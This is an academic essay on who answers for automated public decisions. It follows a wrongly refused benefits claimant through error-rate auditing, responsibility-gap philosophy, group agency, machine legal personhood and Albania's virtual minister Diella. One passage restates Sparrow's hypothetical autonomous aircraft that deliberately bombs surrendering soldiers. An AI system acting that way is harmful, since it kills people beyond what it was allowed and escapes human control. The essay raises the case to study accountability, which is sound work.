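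Lazar's standards also separate questions that a benefits agency might treat as one. An elected government may have the authority to automate, and a tribunal may provide a fair procedure, while the system serves an indefensible purpose, such as discouraging people from claiming. Or a supplier's engineer may choose a sensible way to treat lump sums, but without approval from anyone with authority. High accuracy would not fix either problem.

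### What the view requires

Holding someone answerable for a system takes more than a name on an organisation chart. The arguments so far suggest five conditions:

- **A named owner.** Caputo's proposed "Model and System Dossier", a file that would join the official record, states who owns the system, who may change it and who reviews its performance. The owner needs real power over the system, or she is only there to take the blame.
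- **Recorded goals.** Before launch, the agency writes down what the system is for, which mistakes it regards as worse and who decided this. It also logs every change. Caputo would treat an update that significantly alters outcomes as a change to the rule itself, which requires public notice.
- **Published error rates.** These have to cover different kinds of case and claimant, since a good average can hide a group for which the system hardly works.
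- **Power to stop.** The owner can suspend the system, and so can a court. This is difficult once an agency depends on it. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a faulty system has made could leave millions of people in limbo, and suggests that a court might often do better to order a specific repair. An agency that has kept some trained staff has more choice.
- **Individual remedy.** Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends short letters giving reasons in plain language, and a predictable second look that people can request and that produces a reasoned reply.

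An owner who meets all five still needs a forum with the time and skill to question her. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) argues that automated government in the United Kingdom gets too little public scrutiny both before and after launch, and that Parliament and the courts seem outdated for the task. The British judge Lord Sales (2025) gave a lecture on where judicial review is suited to automated decisions and where it is not yet. The workload is also large. Caputo notes that American federal agencies recently reported 3,611 uses of AI and classified 445 of them as high-impact. He would give much of the work to existing auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which would need more technical staff.

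### A million decisions

Publishing error rates is the easiest condition for an agency to appear to meet. Suppose its software makes one million decisions in a year and gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong. Claimants appeal 5% of the wrong decisions, and tribunals correct all 1,000 of those. Nobody challenges the other 19,000. A minister who reported only the appeals could truthfully tell parliament that tribunals had overturned one decision in a thousand, but the real error rate would be twenty times that.

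Nobody could work out the real rate from the appeals alone. The number of successful appeals is the number of decisions, times the error rate, times the share of errors that people appeal:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1,000

An agency that got only 0.2% of its decisions wrong, and whose claimants appealed half of those, would also have 1,000 successful appeals. That number can fall because the software has improved or because claimants have stopped appealing. The proportion of appeals that succeed is no better a guide to the error rate, since it depends on how many people appeal correct decisions.

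Appeals bring in evidence the agency never had. A tribunal can see from the woman's payslip that the credit was several months' back pay. Suppose 5,000 claimants received overdue wages that year and the software wrongly refused 4,000 of them. If those 4,000 appeal at the usual rate, tribunals will see about 200 such cases. That is enough to reveal the pattern if someone compares the judgments.

To estimate the overall error rate, the owner has to draw decisions at random and have people investigate them afresh. The investigators need to ask for payslips or ring employers, because if they use the same bank data they will agree with the software. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 mistakes, giving an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. About 50 people in the sample would have received overdue wages, and the software would have wrongly refused 40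 of them, so the error rate in that group would be 80% despite the overall rate of 2%.

The owner should therefore publish the estimate from the random sample, with its margin of error, broken down by cause and type of claimant. She should report wrongful payments separately from wrongful refusals, since few people appeal a payment they have received. She should also publish the number of appeals, how many succeeded, and the estimated share of mistakes that people appealed (5% here), which measures how well the remedy works.

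Once the agency knows about the overdue wages, it can look for the other 3,800 people without waiting for them to complain. Sales (2023) points out in *Information Law and Automated Governance* that designers can program an automated process to leave a good audit trail. The agency could then search its records for every refusal based on a single large credit, which it could not do if the reasons existed only in the memories of its former caseworkers. Caputo argues that such steady monitoring is also cheaper and less harmful than waiting for injured people to sue.

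### Values in the settings

An overall error rate does not show which kind of mistake the agency preferred to make. Coglianese imagines a program that reads medical records and grants disability benefit to anyone whose probability of qualifying passes a set threshold. Someone has to choose the threshold. If she raises it, the agency will refuse more disabled people, and if she lowers it, the agency will pay more people who do not qualify. An agency with 15,000 wrongful refusals and 5,000 wrongful payments has the same 2% error rate as one with those figures reversed.

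This political choice can pass for a technical one. Caputo uses the term "value laundering" for settling a contested question inside an opaque system that looks neutral. A legislature can also stay as vague as before and leave an engineer to supply the number, which weakens Coglianese's hope that mathematical objectives will make legislatures more precise.

Caputo would make the agency record how it set such values and handled the trade-offs. Experience in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests that disclosure alone will not be enough. The county's child welfare service uses a model to score the risk to children reported to it. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool had reduced racial disparities. According to Pamuk, county officials never defended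 their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that could reach the families most affected, so the dispute stayed among experts.

Caseworkers make value choices too, and an office has not settled those choices democratically if one of its judges grants nine claims in ten and another grants fewer than one in ten. A threshold is at least a number that a committee can ask about and order the agency to change. The objection is a good reason to require the owner to defend such settings in person, but it does not show that caseworkers should make these choices again.

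### The person behind the average

Suppose the owner has done all this, the error rate is low in every group and parliament is satisfied. The woman still has no answer, because the case for keeping the system doesn't give her a reason to accept a wrong refusal. Maxwell and Tomlinson explain that, under English principles of procedural fairness, the state must generally tell people the grounds for a decision that affects their rights and give them a chance to respond. When the decision involves software, this may require explaining in detail how the software works.

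Pamuk's justification is addressed to the public, and she deliberately moves away from explaining individual outcomes. She is particularly wary of counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for the decision to go their way. She argues that these explanations can give an opaque system power over how people live, and that they place the responsibility on the applicant. The woman's case supports this argument. The agency could correctly tell her that she would have qualified if her employer had paid her on time, but that would be no use to her and would make the refusal seem to result from her circumstances rather than the agency's mistake. She needs to know that the software counted the lump sum as regular income, and she needs somebody to correct the error.

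Coglianese agrees that accuracy is not enough. He proposes that courts recognise a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision, which would require agencies to provide people who listen and help. Automation might free staff to do this. But a sympathetic employee who cannot change the result would be little comfort to someone whose rent is due. Abiri goes further than Coglianese by requiring that the second look be able to correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

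Defenders can fairly reply that their conditions already included an individual remedy. But for that remedy to work, someone or something has to read the payslip and decide whether the refusal was right. If a second program does this, the woman can raise the same complaint again. If a person does it, everyone who appeals gets a human decision. A defender can accept that and say that people should decide the 1,000 appeals and leave the other 999,000 claims to the program.

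Engin and colleagues would not be satisfied, because they do not count a check after the event as presence in the decision. For benefit claims, though, the two sides then differ only on whether a person must decide before a refusal takes effect or whether it is enough that one will decide on request. How much this matters to the woman depends on how long she can manage without the money and whether she is among the 5% who appeal.

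## Whether machine decisions leave a gap in responsibility

A tribunal can order the agency to pay the woman without blaming anyone. She may still want to know whose fault the refusal was, and some philosophers think that when software decides, it may be nobody's. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is fully responsible for a harmful outcome because a machine made the decision, though someone would have been responsible if a person had made it. Such gaps would seem to strengthen the case for involving a person in each decision and weaken the case that an answerable owner is enough. How much they do so depends on which kind of responsibility is missing.

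### Control and knowledge

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, who then worked at a German university's computing centre. He starts from the common view that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the instruction manual or through common knowledge. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in the usual way, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because users have no reason to expect that.

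Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Better engineering would not remove such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Society must either stop using these machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility will not cover everything they do.

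Robert Sparrow came to the same problem from the ethics of war. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There was no targeting error. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He then goes through the candidates for blame:

- The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army of the risk, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
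- The commander sent the aircraft out, but did not choose this target.
- The machine cannot suffer in a way that would make punishing it mean anything, so Sparrow thinks nobody can hold it responsible.

He compares such weapons with child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders don't control them, but not enough to answer for what they do. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

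Both arguments depend on how much the machine decides. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the commander may remain responsible, as she does for a shell that lands off target. He sees a gap only when the machine really chooses its targets. Matthias's argument requires less machine autonomy, but he sees no great problem with programs whose rules people can read and correct. So neither shows that a benefits program with fixed income rules creates a gap. A statistical model that the agency trains once and freezes falls between these cases. Nobody chose the weight it gives to a large bank credit, but the agency can test the model on thousands of old claims before using it on a new one.

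### What exactly is missing

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a definition. On his account, there is a responsibility gap exactly when three things are true:

1. the one who acted is a "merely minimal agent", which has beliefs and makes decisions but is not capable of bearing responsibility;
2. no one is responsible for what it did; and
3. if a human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

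The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which do not seem morally troubling in the same way. Himmelreich admits that the condition still seems to include the actions of animals.

Mainz and colleagues quote the definition's second condition as requiring that no one else is "(fully)" responsible, but Himmelreich's wording does not include "fully". The head of the benefits agency chose the software, so she seems at least partly responsible for what it does. On Himmelreich's wording, her partial responsibility could be enough to close the gap. With "fully" added, a gap remains for whatever share an official would have borne and she does not. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, also treats a gap as a shortfall, between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories allow them to assign. A sceptic can question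 whether that feeling deserves so much trust.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one gap out of at least four. In the benefits office they would look like this:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for the refusal, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability.** The people who use the system cannot explain their own conduct to others. The employee at the counter can tell the woman only that the computer refused her claim.
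- **Public accountability.** The agency cannot explain the refusal to a public forum, for example because the discretion now lies with a private supplier's analysts.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who build and run the system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent such refusals, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The public accountability gap matters most for government because it concerns public bodies' duty to explain themselves to a forum, the first element of Bovens's definition. It doesn't require a machine that learns or surprises its makers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies can produce responsibility gaps with very little artificial intelligence, and a simple table of payment types would be enough if a supplier kept it secret. A culpability gap depends instead on what particular people could have known and controlled. Much of the philosophical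 debate is about culpability, even where the writers say only "responsibility".

### Finding an earlier mistake

Tracing assigns responsibility for an outcome by following it back to an earlier choice. Mainz and colleagues explain it with the example of a drunk driver, who may have had no control over the car when he hit someone. People still blame him because he had control when he decided to drink. In the benefits office, the person responsible might be whoever decided to count every bank credit as income, or a manager who launched the system without testing it on unusual payments. If either of them was careless, there may be no gap in responsibility, even though the mistake was made two years before it hurt anyone.

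Tracing fails when the earlier choice was reasonable. The drunk driver was at fault because he knew, or should have known, how alcohol affects driving. But nobody would blame a sober driver for choosing to drive if his new brakes failed without warning and he crashed. If the agency tested its software properly, found that it made fewer mistakes than the staff, and told parliament about the remaining mistakes, then launching it was the right decision, even though it helped cause the woman's refusal. Sparrow makes the same point about programmers who were not negligent. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without disclosing their dangers, but he treats this as separate from who is responsible for the wait on the 34th floor.

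Knowing that some refusals would be wrong does not by itself put the agency at fault. Anyone who opens a hospital knows that some patients will die of its mistakes. Under Thompson's test, the agency can't plead ignorance if errors of that kind were probable, but whether it did wrong still depends on whether the risk was worth taking. If it was, tracing responsibility back leads to a person who made a decision but did nothing wrong.

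Mainz and colleagues also doubt that tracing always works because, if it did, it would be puzzling that so many people believe in responsibility gaps. This is weak evidence, since many people may be mistaken.

Himmelreich wrote the definition of a gap, but he rejects the argument that autonomous weapons create one because commanders lack control. On his account, a person has control over an outcome if there is some order she can give such that:

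- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander may have no such control over the bombing of these particular soldiers. But she decides whether to send the drone out, so she controls whether anyone faces the risk of a wrongful attack. He thinks her control over that risk is enough to form part of the basis for her responsibility.

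Matthias had already rejected answers of this sort. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts ran within 1% of their best performance, that would not rule out errors, and so would not help decide who is responsible. His dispute with Himmelreich is much like the one over whether a citizen can demand a justification of the system or of the decision to refuse her. Anyone who wants to hold the head of the agency answerable for a 2% error rate has to side with Himmelreich.

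The benefits office is a harder case for Himmelreich than the battlefield, though. He limits his claim to commanders who could have avoided the risk by not deploying the weapon. The government that Mainz and colleagues imagine has no such option, because its officials would wrongly refuse about as many people as the software would. If the head of the agency had kept the staff, some claimants would still have gone without money they were entitled to, so that outcome does not depend on her order. She could still have control, since Himmelreich offers his test only as one sufficient condition. But if she had turned down a cheap check that catches overdue wages, the wrongful refusals it would have prevented would depend on her choice, and tracing would apply to her too.

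### No culprit, or too many

Other philosophers deny the gap without looking for an earlier mistake. Da Silva reports Tigard's view that people see gaps where there are none because they consider only blame. On this view, responsibility also includes answering to others for one's reasons, and existing practices of giving reasons can deal with some cases where no one can be blamed. At the benefits office, the head of the agency could explain to the woman why the software treated her payment as it did, which would help close a public accountability gap. But Da Silva points out that someone may be able to give reasons even when no one is to blame, so a culpability gap could remain.

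According to Mainz and colleagues, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that in each supposed responsibility gap, either someone is indirectly responsible for the harm or no one is to blame for it, so there is no gap. On this view, either the agency should have caught the problem with overdue wages, or it took all reasonable care and the woman was unlucky.

Bad luck is harder to accept from a government than from the weather, because a government has to justify its decisions. The agency refused the claimant in its own name, under a law that entitled her to the benefit, so it owes her the money and an explanation even if everyone there behaved impeccably. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept this, because an agency can owe these things without anyone being at fault. Their view is plausible as a claim about blame, but an agency would be misusing it by citing it to a tribunal as a reason to say nothing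 more.

Kiener (2025), in *AI and responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. Many agents are responsible for the harm AI causes, he argues, and the challenge is dealing with this abundance in practice. The benefits office fits this description fairly well, since the analyst who classified the payments, the manager who bought the system, the head of the agency and the minister might all bear some responsibility for the refusal. This is close to Thompson's problem of many hands. Many people can be to blame with very little public accountability, because if forty people are each responsible for a small part of a failure, a parliamentary committee may struggle to get a full account from any of them.

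Part of the disagreement is older than AI. Since Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, some philosophers have held that our practice of holding people responsible, through attitudes such as resentment, is what makes them responsible. Others think that facts about control and knowledge determine who is responsible, and that the attitudes only respond to those facts. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, looked at seven authors and found none who both believed in the gap and held the first view. This makes sense, because people can adapt the practice to new machines, but adapting it would not restore control that a person has lost.

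Practices of blame can adapt only so far, however. Oimann and Tollon point out that young children would not become morally responsible just because most people started to blame them. The same is true of a junior programmer whom newspapers single out for blame. Public accountability depends much less on this dispute. Parliament can question a minister because she holds the office, whichever theory of blame is right.

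### Agreeing to answer for the machine

If nobody is already responsible, perhaps the law can make someone responsible. Under vicarious liability, employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, even when the employers did nothing wrong. Da Silva describes a proposal by Glavaničová and Pascucci to impose this liability on those who have some, but not total, control over an outcome. They think vicarious liability would best serve the purposes of assigning responsibility, including compensating victims and preventing future harm.

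Da Silva objects that vicarious liability imposes costs on people who are assumed not to be morally responsible, and that it may fail to close the real gap. The first objection has little force in the benefits office, because the agency would pay the arrears from public money and already owed them. The second is correct, but it concerns blame. Vicarious liability can still get the woman her money and give the agency a reason to test its software better, without settling who was at fault.

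It may be fairer to make someone answer for a machine if she has agreed to do so. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for autonomous machines in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers Sparrow's concern that it is unfair to punish a commander for what she could not control, provided that she was free to refuse. Kiener (2022) proposed that someone could also take responsibility after the harm, and then face the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced.

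These proposals face a dilemma that Da Silva takes from Kiener's own criticism of assigning responsibility by role. It is unclear how the head of an organisation can accept blame if she was not at fault, but if she was, she was already responsible, so there was no gap to fill. David Enoch, the philosopher on whose work Kiener draws, thinks that nobody can choose to accept blame. A person can, however, choose to explain, apologise, pay compensation or resign. A minister who sincerely takes "full responsibility" for the software's refusals has promised to do such things, but she has not changed what she did or knew before.

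Forums ask for many of the same things, so taking responsibility voluntarily works better as a form of public accountability than as a way of creating blame. But governments should not rely on volunteers, because a minister who can choose whether to take responsibility has the most reason to decline when the failure is worst. Governments can remove that choice by attaching the duty to an office, as system-level accountability does with its named owner.

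### Living with the gap

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes Königs as saying that responsibility gaps may arise but that we need not be too concerned about them. Da Silva counts Königs among those who try to dissolve the gap. Königs thinks the most compelling worry is that people who cannot be blamed will have less reason to prevent harm. He answers that anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is still blameworthy, however autonomous the system is. A gap remains only where everybody took proper care, and then there was no bad conduct to deter.

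Champagne replies that it is incoherent to accept that there is a responsibility gap but deny that it is a problem, because responsibility is a good thing and a gap is the lack of it. He compares this to saying that a calamity happened but didn't bother anyone. His argument relies too much on definition, since people can agree that nobody is to blame for a refusal and still disagree about whether it would be better if somebody were.

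Champagne's other, more substantial reply concerns Königs's proposal that engineers do more to foresee and limit harm. Champagne thinks nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine, because its actions no longer have the right causal connection to the people who made it. Even the most conscientious company could not control what it did. That seems too strong, since it isn't true of human beings, who are presumably autonomous if anything is. If an agency puts a convicted embezzler in charge of its payments, it cannot escape blame by saying that he stole of his own free will. Champagne also writes that nobody has yet built a robot capable of making its own decisions. By that standard, software that misreads overdue wages in the same way 4,000 times is far from autonomous.

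A lack of culprits might do harm even if it didn't make anyone careless. Danaher has warned that the public expects the law to manage its desire for retribution and may lose trust in the rule of law if there is nobody to punish. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI creates responsibility gaps but thinks people should resist the desire for retribution. In Gogoshin's view, practices of blame were already deeply flawed, and AI does not threaten what is valuable in them. Gogoshin thinks the people behind the AI, and what they want from it, deserve more attention.

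Matthias seems to have moved in a similar direction. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. His complaint is about power, and has little to do with whether a machine can learn. Gogoshin's view of retribution is easy to accept when a benefit has been refused, since most claimants would probably rather get the money they were owed than see somebody dismissed, but it would be harder to defend to the family of someone who had died.

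Danaher has also argued that some gaps are desirable when people face tragic choices, in which even the right decision does harm that seems to call for a response. As Da Silva explains, Danaher considers three ways of dealing with such choices: people can deny that they exist, make them and bear the burden, or delegate them to someone or something else. A housing officer with one flat and two homeless families has to turn one family away, and she may lie awake over it for years, whereas software would not. Danaher thinks delegation is sometimes the best option. But the woman's claim didn't involve a tragic choice, because the law gave the right answer and the office got it wrong.

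Mainz and colleagues make a broader argument that does cover her claim. They think it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, partly because it may lead to blame, punishment and a guilty conscience. They also think it is bad in itself, an idea they take from the philosopher Victor Tadros.

To support this, Mainz and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who is on her way to hospital after a fight with Dora. Both have the same injuries. One of them wrongfully started the fight and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who started it, because the camera footage is corrupted and neither remembers what happened. A parent would still hope that Anna was not the attacker. Since nobody will ever blame Anna and she will never feel guilty, they argue that the explanation must be that doing wrong is bad for her in itself. A government whose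 officials and software would make the same errors therefore has a reason to choose the software, because its mistakes wrong claimants without making any official responsible for a wrong. Mainz and colleagues accept that other reasons may outweigh this one.

The example is persuasive about a violent attack but less so about an official who misreads a payment because she has forty files to clear, since an honest mistake under pressure hardly makes her life go worse. The argument is stronger where officials are cruel or prejudiced, but then the claimants' interests are already a better reason to replace those officials. The argument also requires the woman to accept a system partly because it is good for the people who would otherwise have refused her, and she might wonder why their benefit should count for much.

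Mainz and colleagues write about moral responsibility, but part of their argument also applies to public accountability. They say that being held responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person, whether or not she deserves it. A minister is harmed in this way if parliament forces her out over the software, but she accepted that risk when she took office, and the public needs somebody it can remove.

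### Two versions of the same refusal

Public accountability for a decision is possible even when no one can be blamed for it, as two versions of the woman's case show.

In the first, the agency tests its software on thousands of old claims, including some with overdue wages, and it works well. After the launch, a payroll company changes how it labels back pay without telling anyone, and the software starts treating it as salary. An official who saw a payment four times the usual size and didn't ask about it would have been at fault, but no official made this decision, and the people who built and ran the system took every reasonable precaution. Nobody is to blame, so there is a culpability gap. Public accountability still works, because the head of the agency uses the log to explain the error to the tribunal and to parliament, which can question her and decide whether to impose consequences.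 The agency also pays the woman and finds the other people it refused for the same reason.

In the second version, an analyst at the supplier notices before the launch that the software counts overdue wages as regular income. He keeps quiet because his firm will lose a bonus if the system is late. He is to blame because he knew about the error and could have prevented it. But the supplier treats its code and test results as trade secrets, and the agency's contract gives it no right to see them. The agency can tell the tribunal that the software refused the claim, but not why. Nobody outside the firm learns that the analyst exists, so there is a gap in public accountability even though someone is culpable.

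The remedies also differ. Da Silva points out that requiring AI systems to be explainable could improve public accountability but still leave a culpability gap. In the first version, the agency has already explained everything, and more explanation will not identify anyone to blame. In the second, better contract terms would have helped the woman more than a better theory of moral responsibility.

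Engin and colleagues' argument for a non-delegable core relies on the claim that software cannot bear responsibility. If they mean blame, they are right that an automated office may have nobody to blame for a particular refusal. But they would then have to explain why the state owes the woman someone to blame, as well as her money, an explanation and a minister whom parliament can remove. The most likely reason is dignity, which is a weaker reason for benefit claims than for prison sentences. If they mean public accountability, automation need not leave a gap, and a government can avoid much of any gap by refusing to buy software it cannot inspect or explain.

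## Whether an organisation or a machine can be the one that answers

When a tribunal orders the benefits agency to pay the refused woman, an organisation has to obey. People accept this even though an agency has no conscience and cannot feel ashamed. If the agency can answer for a refusal, perhaps the software could too, and it would matter less that no person made the decision. The philosopher Christian List has defended a cautious version of this idea, building on his earlier work with Philip Pettit about how groups think and act.

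### A view that none of the directors holds

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on those goals in light of those beliefs. Companies, courts and states can all qualify. List's main argument is that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which gives a provisional reason to think they are. People who happen to be walking down the same street do not form an agent, because nothing they do together needs explaining in that way.

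An agency's beliefs can differ from what most of its members believe, as List and Pettit's work on voting shows. Suppose the benefits agency has three directors, and under its rules it will launch the software if, and only if, the software is accurate enough, the software is lawful, and the appeals staff are ready. The directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Accurate enough? | Lawful? | Appeals staff ready? | Launch? |
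|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Operations director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the agency launches the software although every director thinks it should not. In a direct vote they would have rejected the launch unanimously, but the agency would then have accepted all three conditions while rejecting the conclusion that follows from them under its own rule. More generally, a group that settles every question by its members' votes on that question alone cannot be sure of staying consistent.

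If the launch goes badly, a parliamentary committee will find that the reasoning behind it belonged to the agency and to none of the directors. List concludes that it may not always be plausible to hold the members responsible for what such a group does. This seems too lenient towards three people in a room, since any of them could have noticed the result and objected, and they may have chosen the voting rule themselves. List accepts that members are responsible for what they knowingly carry out, authorise or design. He denies only that their shares of responsibility must add up to what one person would have borne for the same act, which is close to what Thompson conceded about large organisations.

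List uses Pettit's example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, yet the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap in responsibility.

Wanting someone to blame is not enough, however. A hurricane does not become responsible for its damage because nobody else is. For List, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

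- **Moral agency.** It can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It can choose between its options.

A well-run company can meet these conditions with the help of a compliance department or an ethics committee. Outsiders can then argue with the company, and it can give reasons and change course. Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable".

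Automation can make an agency less fit to answer for its decisions. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the agency lacks knowledge of how the software works, and if only the supplier may change the software, the agency also lacks much of the control over it. List thinks regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that keep them fit to be held responsible. Applied to a public agency, that principle would rule out signing a contract with these terms.

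### The same conditions for a machine

List describes an organisation as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If an organisation can meet the three conditions, he sees no reason in principle why a computer could not. He does not claim that any existing system meets them. Many systems pursue goals, but he sees a big gap between that and judging whether a goal, or a way of reaching it, is right.

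He suggests two ways to close the gap. Developers could program moral constraints into the system, which are easier to check in advance but require someone to write morality as code. Or they could train the system on many cases paired with the right responses, which may bring it closer to human judgement, but it is harder to verify that the training has worked. For the benefits software, a constraint might forbid any refusal based on one unusual payment. Training might teach the software to recognise unfairness in cases that nobody had listed.

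List thinks nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful act because "the algorithm did it". In high-stakes settings, he would permit autonomous systems only if they meet the conditions for responsibility or if legal representatives take full responsibility for them. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

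Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring a "moral" machine is too demanding, because building one is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He also argues that responsibility can be transferred only by applying norms about group responsibility that people can already justify without mentioning AI. This seems right about the benefits office. The agency should answer for the software because it uses the software to exercise public power, and it would have the same duty if it had used a badly designed paper form.

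Another weak point in the comparison between organisations and machines, which List discusses, is that an organisation may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can. List answers that what matters is whether the organisation responds, not how. That is a fair answer about reasoning, but less so about consequences. When parliament criticises the agency, somebody there reads the criticism, understands it, and may lose her job if she ignores it, whereas the software has no members with anything to lose.

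### Sanctions and norms

Sparrow thought that punishing a machine would mean nothing because it cannot suffer. A company cannot suffer either, yet fines work on companies because they take money that owners and managers want. A fine might even change the behaviour of an AI agent, if the agent needed its budget to reach a goal and could learn to avoid whatever had led to the fine. But the agency could produce the same change by retraining it, and the woman could not recognise the fine as someone answering to her.

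In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that calling the operations of autonomous AI legal or illegal is a category mistake, because the AI has no legal personality and sanctions cannot influence it. On this view, autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that courts and states cannot hold to account. The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a system that somebody owns or runs. A dog also has no legal personality and does not understand fines, but the law makes owners pay for dog bites.

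A deeper objection is that a machine might not be able to respond to norms at all. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that large language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot. In that method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. The score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, so the system can trade any of them for enough of another.

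According to Sarma, an agent governed by norms needs two things that this training excludes. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score better. In Sarma's example, an aircraft's instruments contradict one another in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating from the bad readings, but a human pilot overrides it because continuing on such readings is impermissible. Sarma argues that a very large penalty in the score would not make a boundary absolute, because the system would still weigh the penalty against possible gains. Better training could not help either, because the limit comes from optimisation itself.

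If Sarma is right, List's training method can never produce a responsible machine, at least of this type. But Sarma infers what a system can do from how developers trained it, and that inference is doubtful. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced people who keep promises even when this disadvantages them. Similarly, a model that scored well in training need not calculate a score when it answers. Developers can also put a model inside a larger system that stops it under set conditions, but Sarma would call this following a rule rather than a norm, because norms have to cover cases that no rule anticipated.

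The standard is also hard for organisations to meet. Sarma means it to apply to institutions as well as machines, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested agent better than any human does. A firm that would break any law for enough profit would fail Sarma's test, yet courts routinely hold such firms liable. So Sarma's argument, even if sound, bears on whether anyone can blame a machine or trust its judgement, but does not settle who should pay or explain.

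### Making software a legal person

The law can create a legal person without first finding a moral agent. Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, for example to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have it because they could not do business without it. List thinks some future systems might similarly need a limited legal status to do their work. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots responsible for repairing damage they caused.

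The main objection to making a machine a legal person is that the people behind it could use it to shield themselves from liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). Suppose the benefits agency registered its software as a legal person, gave it €100,000, and made it solely liable for its mistakes. If it wrongly refused 4,000 people who had received overdue wages, and each was owed €500, the claims would total €2 million and the claimants could recover only five cents of each euro owed.

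Companies with limited liability raise the same problem, but their directors have legal duties, and courts can sometimes hold the owners liable when a company exists only to avoid debts. Requiring electronic persons to carry enough insurance to cover every claim would protect claimants, but the agency could buy that insurance without making its software a legal person. Legal personality might be convenient for a system that has to make contracts, but it gives the refused woman nothing she could not get by suing the agency.

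### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a piece of software called Diella would serve as a minister. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama said it would award all public tenders and free them entirely from corruption. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, the government had given no details of how people would oversee Diella.

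According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama later told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals. This argument has some force against bribery in a small country where officials and bidders often know one another. But no forum can sanction an official who fears no reprisals, so the trait that makes Diella appealing as an incorruptible buyer also prevents it from being the party that answers for the purchase.

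The presidential decrees that appointed the government made a person, Prime Minister Rama, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. According to *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly*, Rama gave Diella his own speaking time in parliament because the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. Diella does, in a sense, sign documents. According to the government's website, as reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, 36,000 documents from the services portal carry Diella's digital seal.

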